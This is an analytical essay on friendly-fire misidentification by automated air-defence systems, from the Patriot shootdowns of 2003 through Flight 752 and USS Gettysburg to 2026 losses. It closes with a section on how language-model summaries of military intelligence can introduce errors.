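The Army nevertheless came out of the war with more faith in automation. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. At lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, many more objects can be mistaken for missiles, and Patriot crews were at first told not to use the mode. But Scuds left too little time to work any other way, and apparent success against them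 made automatic mode standard.

In 2003 the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this error partly to the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for identifying such missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending jet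 could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Patriot crew queried the aircraft by IFF and got no reply. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The television reporter Robert Riggs (2004) recalls in *Blue On Blue* that another battery first heard that the dead airmen were at fault, but the inquiry concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off.

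The computer's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of an IFF reply, so the crew's IFF query largely repeated a test behind that classification and added less evidence than it seemed to. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. The inquiry lists this as a contributory factor, though Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

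The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider air picture that might have identified the Tornado.

The inquiry gives the crew about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different intervals. The crew might have been able to call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

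Neither crew broke the rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. The Tornado's pilot was keeping to the published speeds and heights for his return, which should have helped identify his aircraft as friendly, but the planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. The Tornado crew could not use the procedures for a failed transponder because they did not know that theirs had failed.

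### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot received an ambiguous cockpit warning that a ground radar was tracking him, took the radar for an Iraqi one, and fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar, but Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no American casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former chief weapons tester, who thought the pilot may not have known it was a Patriot and "did the right thing".

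It is less clear what was happening at the battery. The Los Angeles Times describes the lock as preparation for a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says instead that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery in automatic mode, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16's IFF signal. StrategyPage's account is weak evidence. An article from The Register in the AI Incident Database quotes Riggs, who was with the battery, as saying that everyone there mistook the American missile for a mortar attack. The mortar fire in StrategyPage's account may have been that missile exploding.

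In the incident, a real anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot battery and damaged its radar, which also gives some idea of what was at stake in the Tornado decision. Another such missile might have killed the crew or left nearby troops open to a ballistic missile. Still, missing an anti-radiation missile would usually do far less harm than missing a chemical warhead aimed at an army base. Crews should therefore need stronger evidence before firing at a suspected anti-radiation missile, especially when it might be an aircraft with two people in it.

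### Two batteries and a command centre

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. According to Hawley, they had crews keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s, one flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, were near Karbala on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events from Central Command's summary. The crew of one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the supposed missile too, and its crew decided it was heading for them. The reports made all three groups "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same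 hostile missile". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

The second battery was apparently Echo Battery. According to Riggs's sources, its screen showed a more convincing missile than any false one the crew had seen before. The screen gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position, and indicated that several batteries were tracking the object. The crew could have pressed a tab to see the object's speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked.

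This was much weaker confirmation than it seemed. The two batteries had the same kind of radar and software, so a fault that produced a false missile on one screen could well produce one on the other. The computer had calculated the launch and impact points from the suspect track, so those points were not independent evidence that the track was right. The command centre added another officer's judgement but had no radar of its own.

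Hawley disagrees with Central Command about both the track and the order. He writes that the track later turned out to be electromagnetic interference and that no missile existed. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. He also believes that the officer in the command centre who said "Bring your launchers to ready" wanted only to prepare, not to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The standby rule had given commanders a second look, but it also meant that a routine order to ready the launchers caused one to fire.

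Which checks could have saved White depends on what produced the track. If it was his aircraft, its speed should have shown that it was an aircraft. But if it came from interference, the displayed speed could have been anything, and an IFF query aimed at the false position might have gone unanswered even if his transponder was working. Recordings might have shown which explanation was right, but according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

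About 100 miles to the south, the screen at Alpha Battery (a different unit from the one at Dhahran) relabelled the second F/A-18 from an unknown object to a missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat and took the time to examine the flight data. They held fire, and the pilot survived. The next day Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the crew were out of contact with the command centre. They had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, so they did not. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case the crew were right, but the same distrust could have led them to let a real missile through.

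The Army had some warning of this problem too. Before the invasion, Riggs had watched soldiers in Kuwait react to a missile symbol until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. According to White's father, nobody told the pilots either.

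### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mislabelled 1 sortie in 10,000 as a missile, a rate invented here to illustrate the base-rate problem, it would produce 4.1 false labels alongside nine correct ones. About 31% of the missile labels would then be false, although the software had classified 99.99% of the sorties correctly.

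The reported rate of friendly fire was 18%, or 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Those two errors amount to one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The 18% is lower than the 31% in the illustration, but it is a share of shots, whereas the 31% is a share of missile labels, and crews held fire on many false tracks. Riggs writes of hundreds of false tracks, most of them with no aircraft behind them. If he is right, far more than 31% of the missile labels were false. However, Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews let six more Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land. Including those six brings the number of real missiles to 15 and lowers the 31% to 21%. The friendly fire rate is also imprecise because, with only 11 engagements, two errors are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

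The average also doesn't reflect the Tornado's situation. Central Command's April 2003 list of Iraqi weapons included ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation missile label on a Patriot screen during the war was false, however rarely the software made that mistake.

Better IFF would have left fewer aircraft to classify. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The panel also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably match and share their tracks. A battery could therefore be "very much alone", without independent confirmation that might have corrected its mistakes.

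### Hawley on watching a machine

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be alert at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley led the work that followed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes a scale of automation with ten levels. At one level the computer acts if the operator approves, and at the next it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. Patriot's two modes roughly match these adjacent levels, but in the second mode the operator's main job is to watch.

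People are bad at supervising automated systems. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even motivated operators could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Designers also tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, and the remaining tasks may not form a coherent job. An operator who rarely controls an engagement loses practice and takes longer to understand a failure. Yet the operator is there to catch the rare cases that the computer gets wrong, which are usually the hardest.

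According to Hawley, tests before 2003 had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested that assumption. He also criticises the Army for teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, and for often putting inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training by "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

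The evidence for the training argument is stronger than the evidence for boredom. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was watching for missiles and queried the aircraft before firing. Echo's crew was on high alert. Both crews followed wrong advice, whereas poor vigilance mainly explains missed events. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so his account is more than hindsight, but the warning also gives him a stake in being right. The Defense Science Board supported him on the main points and recommended more operator control and training with "unbriefed surprises".

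Operators trained to question the computer also need other information to check it against. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, define "positive human control" as a firing decision based on conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have reasoned carefully and still found little on their screen to contradict the system's label. The British remedies may have been more useful to them than training. The inquiry's reviewer recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

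In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that led to them were still frequent, according to Hawley. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than the existing standard provided. The test included a larger command team, modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers and meant to have a fuller picture than two people in a van could. The Vincennes had such a centre, but its crew still repeated one another's error. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the computer's labels, but Hawley wrote that training was not much longer and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient.

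### When missiles arrive in numbers

Hawley would keep automatic mode. He accepts that operators could not cope with a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. If 12 missiles arrived within a minute and a crew needed ten seconds to check each, the crew could check only six in that minute. He also accepts that crews who trust the computer too little could get people killed in such an attack.

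Missile labels are more reliable in a large attack. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles during the same 41,000 sorties, and the software had still mislabelled one sortie in 10,000, only 4% of the missile labels would have been false. Automatic mode is therefore most accurate when crews have the least time to check it. But in 2003 there were few missiles and many aircraft, and the Defense Science Board judged that a largely automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks was a poor match for those conditions.

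The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi missiles in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives, and he hoped the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations. Coyle replied, in effect, that giving operators more say need not add much time.

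Spring's argument has some merit if only expected deaths count, because even with hundreds of false tracks, a ballistic-missile label was probably right more than 1% of the time, the threshold derived from Bertuccelli's figures. But Alpha's officers had time to look at the flight data before they decided.

Echo Battery was already following an obvious compromise when White was killed. It used automatic mode only against ballistic missiles and left aircraft to the crew. This did not protect him, because the computer's label determined which targets automatic mode could engage, and the computer had mislabeled his aircraft as a missile.

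After his death, commanders went much further. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, they barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF. Hawley adds that the Air Force forbade the batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. He thought this had effectively taken Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. No more Iraqi missiles came within reach of the batteries, so the restriction was never tested.

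## Shootdowns and missed attacks, 2020 to 2026

In January 2020 an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from the aircraft carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed another. Both crews mistook a harmless aircraft for an attacker, as the crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot crews had done. In both cases an equipment fault also changed the meaning of what was on the screen, and the people who decided to fire apparently did not know about the fault.

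### Flight 752

On the night of the shootdown, Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and expected a counterstrike. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. At about 4 a.m. Iran raised the alert level of its air defences, according to World of Aviation, and the military took over authorising departures. At 6:10 the military cleared Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv.

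Iran's investigators described what followed in a factual report that July, the Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020). WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) reports that the chain of errors began when an air-defence unit changed position and nobody realigned its radar. The unit was a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. A radar on a vehicle measures an aircraft's direction relative to the vehicle, so the system needs a correct north reference to place the aircraft on a map. The crew had not reset north after the move, so every direction on the screen was wrong by about 107°. Iran's final report, in 2021, put the error at 105°.

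Janes notes that the July report gave the airliner's false bearing as 52° in the text and 56° on a map. Both bearings point northeast, so they make sense only as the aircraft's apparent course. An aircraft on a course of 52° comes from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Turning that course back by 107° gives 305°, roughly northwest, which fits an airliner leaving an airport southeast of the unit.

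A 107° error makes an aircraft 10 km away appear about 16 km from its true position. But the error rotates the whole picture without changing an aircraft's distance, height or speed, so the operator should still have had correct figures for a climbing airliner. Rappler reports that Iran's investigators held that he could have identified it despite the false direction. Perhaps he could have, but the error had also falsified where the aircraft seemed to come from, and the American officers whom Liebhaber and Feher studied gave more weight to an aircraft's origin than to anything else.

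The operator tried to report the target to the Air Defence Coordination Centre within 30 seconds of detecting it but got no answer. According to World of Aviation, Iran's procedures did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the centre. He fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the target. Thirty seconds later he fired again because the target was still on the same path. Its unchanged path suggested that the first missile had not brought the aircraft down, but it did not show that the aircraft was hostile.

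The centre had the airliner's flight plan, so a reply from the centre might have saved the aircraft. But the operator would have described an aircraft coming from the southwest, and an officer checking that against the list of departures would have found no airliner there and might have confirmed the threat. To catch the error, the officer would have had to look at another radar and notice that it showed nothing in the southwest.

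Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents on the flight, and a team of its officials examined Iran's account using classified intelligence. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts much of that account but disputes that the operator's errors were enough to explain the disaster. The team judged that the misalignment was likely and consistent with the Tor's technical specifications, and it knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that the operator fired without approval.

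One of its reasons was that the unit had operated for six hours without anyone correcting the alignment. Four other airliners had taken off from the same airport immediately before Flight 752. If the Tor's radar detected any of them, it would have shown them in the wrong place too, and a comparison with the departure list would have exposed the error. In the longer text, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team argues that the misalignment should have been obvious to the unit's immediate commanders, who had very likely discussed the earlier flights with the operator. The team inferred these discussions from Iran's stated procedures because Canada had no access to the witnesses. Iran could have refuted the inference with records of those exchanges, but it gave no substantive information about its command procedures or the operator's training.

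The team's other main criticism, which applies regardless of what happened inside the unit, is that Iran placed missile units on high alert next to an international airport but left the airspace open and did not warn the airlines. Iran's only safeguard was the military clearance before take-off. This let the coordination centre identify harmless aircraft, but it did not help an operator who could not reach the centre. Iran's final report partly conceded the point, finding that ineffective risk management "failed to protect the flight safety" of the airliner (quoted in Werfelman, 2021, *Mistaken Identity*). Closing the airspace for the night would have delayed some passengers but protected them from a misaligned radar, even if nobody had found the fault.

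### Tower 22

A crew can also mistake an attacker for a friend, or never detect it. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border, and killed three soldiers. Officials first told reporters that the defenders had confused the drone with an American one returning at about the same time. But within days, the press reported that, according to a preliminary military assessment, the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect.

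The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the defenders mistook the drone for one of their own, they needed a better way to identify returning aircraft. If they never saw it, they had no track to judge, like the Patriot crew at Dhahran, and needed sensors that could cover low altitudes. In that case, a stricter rule for returning drones would put more American drones at risk from friendly fire without making low-flying attackers easier to detect.

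### The Gettysburg's night

The Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, ran air defence for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The strike group entered the Red Sea in mid-December 2024 to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships there. A year later the Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation report.

The investigators found that the cruiser Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's strike group on only 7 of the 45 days before the shootdown. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. The Gettysburg rejoined the carrier three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Yemen. Its watch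 team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

The carrier launched those strikes at about 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to raise concerns.

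As the defending jets returned, the Gettysburg's combat information centre changed shifts. The ship also reduced the coverage of its main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the first shot. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft, an E-2D Hawkeye, was not working properly, and neither was the cruiser's IFF.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of recurring IFF faults. One was "stale IFF video", which presumably means old replies stayed on the display. A jet flying at 300 knots covers about 4.6 km in 30 seconds, so a reply that old would appear well behind the aircraft's radar symbol. At other times the system did not display Mode 5 replies, or failed to correlate replies with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships combine their radar measurements.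 A pilot's transponder could therefore answer correctly while the track on the cruiser's screen remained unidentified.

Link 16 should have given the crew a second way to recognise the jets, because friendly aircraft use it to broadcast their position and identity. The long outage had ended more than two hours before the shootdown, but the investigators listed a fault in this function among the ship's deficiencies.

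None of these problems was new. Early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the systems that connected the Gettysburg with other units, according to Business Insider. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, but does not name its source. If that figure is roughly right, most watches would have included a failure.

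But the operators who had just come on shift did not know that the IFF system was faulty (The Washington Times, 2025). Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. When two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", the team on duty took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had fired earlier.

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. Its crew watched a missile rise from the Gettysburg and assumed it was meant for a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. They tried to outrun the missile with their afterburners, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

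Both launches happened between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on a contact that others had labelled a missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, according to TWZ. The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

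By then an order could not have helped either jet. An order given in the first minute might have saved the second jet, and in American usage an order to hold fire also covers destroying missiles already in flight. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators concluded the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. He would have had a minute or less to hear the warning, believe it and get an order through to a ship that was missing other calls, so preventing the first shot was a more realistic aim.

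### What a missing reply is worth

The fault mattered so much because a missing IFF reply is informative only if the equipment works. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft, and a missile never replies. Silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so a crew that would otherwise put the chance of a missile at 10% should raise it to 85% when no reply comes. But if the equipment fails half of the time, friendly aircraft will be silent 51% of the time. Silence is then only about twice as likely from a missile, and the crew should raise its estimate only to 18%.

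The table adds a second missing signal, the Link 16 position report, which is assumed to be as reliable as IFF and to fail independently of it. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on what the crew believes about its equipment.

| State of the equipment | Probability of a missile with no IFF reply | Probability with no IFF reply and no Link 16 report |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems work | 85% | 99.6% |
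| Each fails half of the time | 18% | 30% |
| Both are out of action | 10% | 10% |

If Link 16 and IFF are both down but the crew thinks they work, it will be almost certain of an attack even though it has learned nothing. The investigators blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also found the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles the omission errors of the students in the flight simulator, although the Gettysburg's crew failed to recognize two friendly jets.

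### Why the investigators still called it wrong

The investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained Hodges. They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They still concluded that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him.

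If only expected deaths count, Hodges has a better defence than that wording suggests. The attack on the Stark killed 37 people, and an F/A-18F carries a crew of two. With those losses, firing is justified when the chance of a missile is above 2/39, or about 5%. Even the bottom row of the table is above that threshold, so a captain who knew that both systems were useless could still have justified firing at a 10% chance of a missile. A hit on a carrier might kill many more people, which would lower the threshold further.

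But the 10% was also an assumption, and it was probably much too high for an aircraft approaching the Truman while the carrier's jets were returning to land. The cruiser's crew believed all the jets had landed, so they ruled out the most likely explanation for an unknown aircraft, that it was a returning jet. The carrier's crew could have corrected them because they knew how many jets had taken off and landed. That count didn't depend on the cruiser's IFF or Link 16, so it would have been independent confirmation of the kind the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries lacked.

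The investigators also found that watch teams across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. If so, Hodges could have had someone check before he fired. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as citing "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The published accounts do not list these data points, but speed may have been one, because a jet about to land on a carrier flies much more slowly than a cruise missile.

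The investigators judged Hodges on more than the last few minutes. They held that he had been able to understand and reduce both the defects in his equipment and the weaknesses of his watch team. A captain who knows that his IFF is unreliable can make sure each new shift knows too, or require a call to the carrier before anyone fires at an unknown aircraft. This seems a fairer criticism than one based only on how he read the screen that night.

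Vice Admiral George Wikoff, a superior of Hodges who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. The group had left the IFF faults largely unaddressed and had been approved to deploy after a two-day exercise. The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025, at the end of a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times. It has not disclosed what penalties it imposed on him or anyone else.

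### Repairs and retraining

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong. It does not mention the equipment. An article in The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes the faults in the IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.

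Navy officials who briefed reporters were more open about the technical problems. They had found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. The fighting, which involved more than 30 surface warships, had revealed risky errors in the Aegis software. By December 2025, a year after the shootdown, the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting them, and one official described the fleet as still "on a path" to clearing the backlog.

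The Navy began 15 training initiatives for crews, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships. The admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending the report to dozens of units. Better training should help a watch team question a track, and repairs should reduce the number of doubtful tracks. An incoming shift would still need to be told which systems are down that night. A status report at every handover would take little effort, but it would work only if the people going off duty reported even the faults they had lived with for weeks.

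The Navy also has to keep crews willing to act, because the threat to the Truman was real. The Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023. In April 2025 the carrier turned hard at 30 knots to evade a ballistic missile, and an F/A-18 that sailors were moving rolled out of the hangar and sank. Investigators mainly blamed the jet's brakes, and said poor communication between the bridge and the crews handling aircraft made the problem worse. An evasive turn doesn't endanger aircraft in flight, but this one contributed to the loss of a $36 million jet.

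### Losses in the war with Iran

The United States lost three more aircraft, all F-15Es, to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026, during its war with Iran. Early press reports attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected. Iranian media first credited an Iranian missile, but Iran's military denied responsibility. Early reports in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* said that American intelligence had seen no flashes on the ground and that Iranian officials had asked in intercepted messages who downed the jet. As in 1979, the lack of a visible launch was evidence against an enemy missile. Officials had not yet ruled out hostile fire or a mechanical failure.

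US Central Command has since said, in a preliminary assessment, that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (D'Urso, 2026, *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz*). The command added that Iranian forces had launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces beforehand. It did not say in the statement what the other pilot saw or whether any equipment had failed.

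An American official told CNN that near-misses between friendly forces had been common in the strait. Pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down, so it is "hard to tell what's what". If near-misses are common, the number of aircraft lost is a poor guide to how often crews misidentify their own side. In an earlier case, in February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake. Business Insider reported that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned.

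### Whether the crew knew

According to Iran's account of Flight 752, the operator did not know that his radar was misaligned. No single aircraft on his screen would have revealed the error, because the misalignment rotated all of them by the same angle. On the Gettysburg, sailors had seen the IFF fail repeatedly, but the people on watch when the jets returned did not know this. At Tower 22, if the preliminary assessment is right, the defenders could not have known about that particular drone, though they could have known in advance that their sensors covered low altitudes poorly. It is not yet clear what the people involved in the F-16 case knew or could have known, because the investigation had barely begun in early December 2026.

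Knowing about the fault would have helped in both cases, even without a way to correct it. The Iranian operator needed to know the size of the error to use his radar properly, but just knowing that its directions were unreliable would have removed his main reason to suspect an attack from Iraq. The Gettysburg's crew could not have repaired the IFF in the minutes available, but it could have stopped treating a missing reply as evidence of a threat. In the earlier example of layered defence, firing at once was best only if the probability of a real threat was above about 64%. A crew that trusted its IFF and put that probability at 85% would fire, while one that knew about the fault and put it at 18% would check first.

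A crew that has learned to discount a missing IFF reply will take longer to shoot at a real cruise missile, which does not reply either. Echo Battery's crew took that risk in 2003 when it held fire on 15 supposed missiles. A warning that the IFF is unreliable is therefore most useful to a crew that has another way to identify aircraft, such as a line to the carrier.

Crews can sometimes find a fault by checking the equipment against something they have already identified. The Tor's crew could have used the airliners that left Tehran before Flight 752 to check the system's alignment. The Gettysburg's crew could have used the ship's own helicopter to check its IFF, if the helicopter's transponder was on. This check works well for a constant error like the Tor's, but an intermittent fault like the Gettysburg's is harder to catch because the system may identify the helicopter correctly and fail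 to identify a jet a minute later.

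## AI summaries of sensor and intelligence data, 2024 to 2026

The Tor operator near Tehran and the crew of the Gettysburg based their decisions on screen symbols, each standing for one object. Since late 2024, the US military has also used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search intelligence and turn it into prose. Software may now combine many reports of different ages into a single sentence that a commander reads about a threat. In spring 2026, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report written this way.

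### Maven and GenAI.mil

The main American system for combining battlefield data is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used AI to search drone footage for militant hideouts. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven now takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data. Commanders used to consult eight or nine systems, but now they see one combined picture. When they click on a target, Maven proposes a unit to attack it, a direction of attack and the munitions to use.

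Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says Claude scans and summarises documents. Klare adds that the combined system can list targets by type, rank them, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. Accounts differ on how close this comes to choosing targets. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since a ranked list of points of interest becomes a target list once an officer approves it. The Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance,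 and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, is a general chatbot service that lets military staff ask questions or supply documents and replies in text. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising that it would do research, format documents and analyse video and images. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. That is perhaps a few dozen prompts each, so many users had little chance to learn what kinds of mistakes it makes.

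### From an alarm to a paragraph

An older AI tool at the CIA alerted analysts outside working hours to possibly important developments (Fortune, 2024). The alerts could not describe the event because the details were classified, so they only prompted analysts to come in and look. The analysts then had to read the original material, whereas an analyst with a summary may read nothing else.

An alarm also signals only one thing, which is right or wrong, so staff can count false alarms and misses. A summary contains many claims, any of which can be wrong. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a ten-sentence summary has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Some errors will be harmless, such as a misspelt port name, but others will be about whether the object is a weapon.

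Software usually produces an AI summary in several steps, and information can be lost at each one. It first searches a large store of documents and selects a few. The reader doesn't see what the search missed. If the summary doesn't mention a threat, there may be no report of one, the search may have missed the report, or the model may have left it out.

An intelligence report can include several different times: when something happened, when a sensor recorded it, when an analyst wrote about it and when the report arrived. If the software selects a paragraph and passes it to the model without its header, the model has no observation time to repeat. It may give the arrival time instead or write in the present tense, which makes stale data look current.

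Next, the model merges passages that seem to be about the same thing, the way a radar system correlates detections. Unless someone traces them to their source, two reports based on one photograph will look like independent confirmation, as the reports from two Patriot batteries did in 2003.

Finally, the model writes the text by generating a likely continuation word by word, and it can state a guess as fluently as a measurement. It can easily drop a qualifier such as an analyst's "possibly", often making the sentence read more smoothly.

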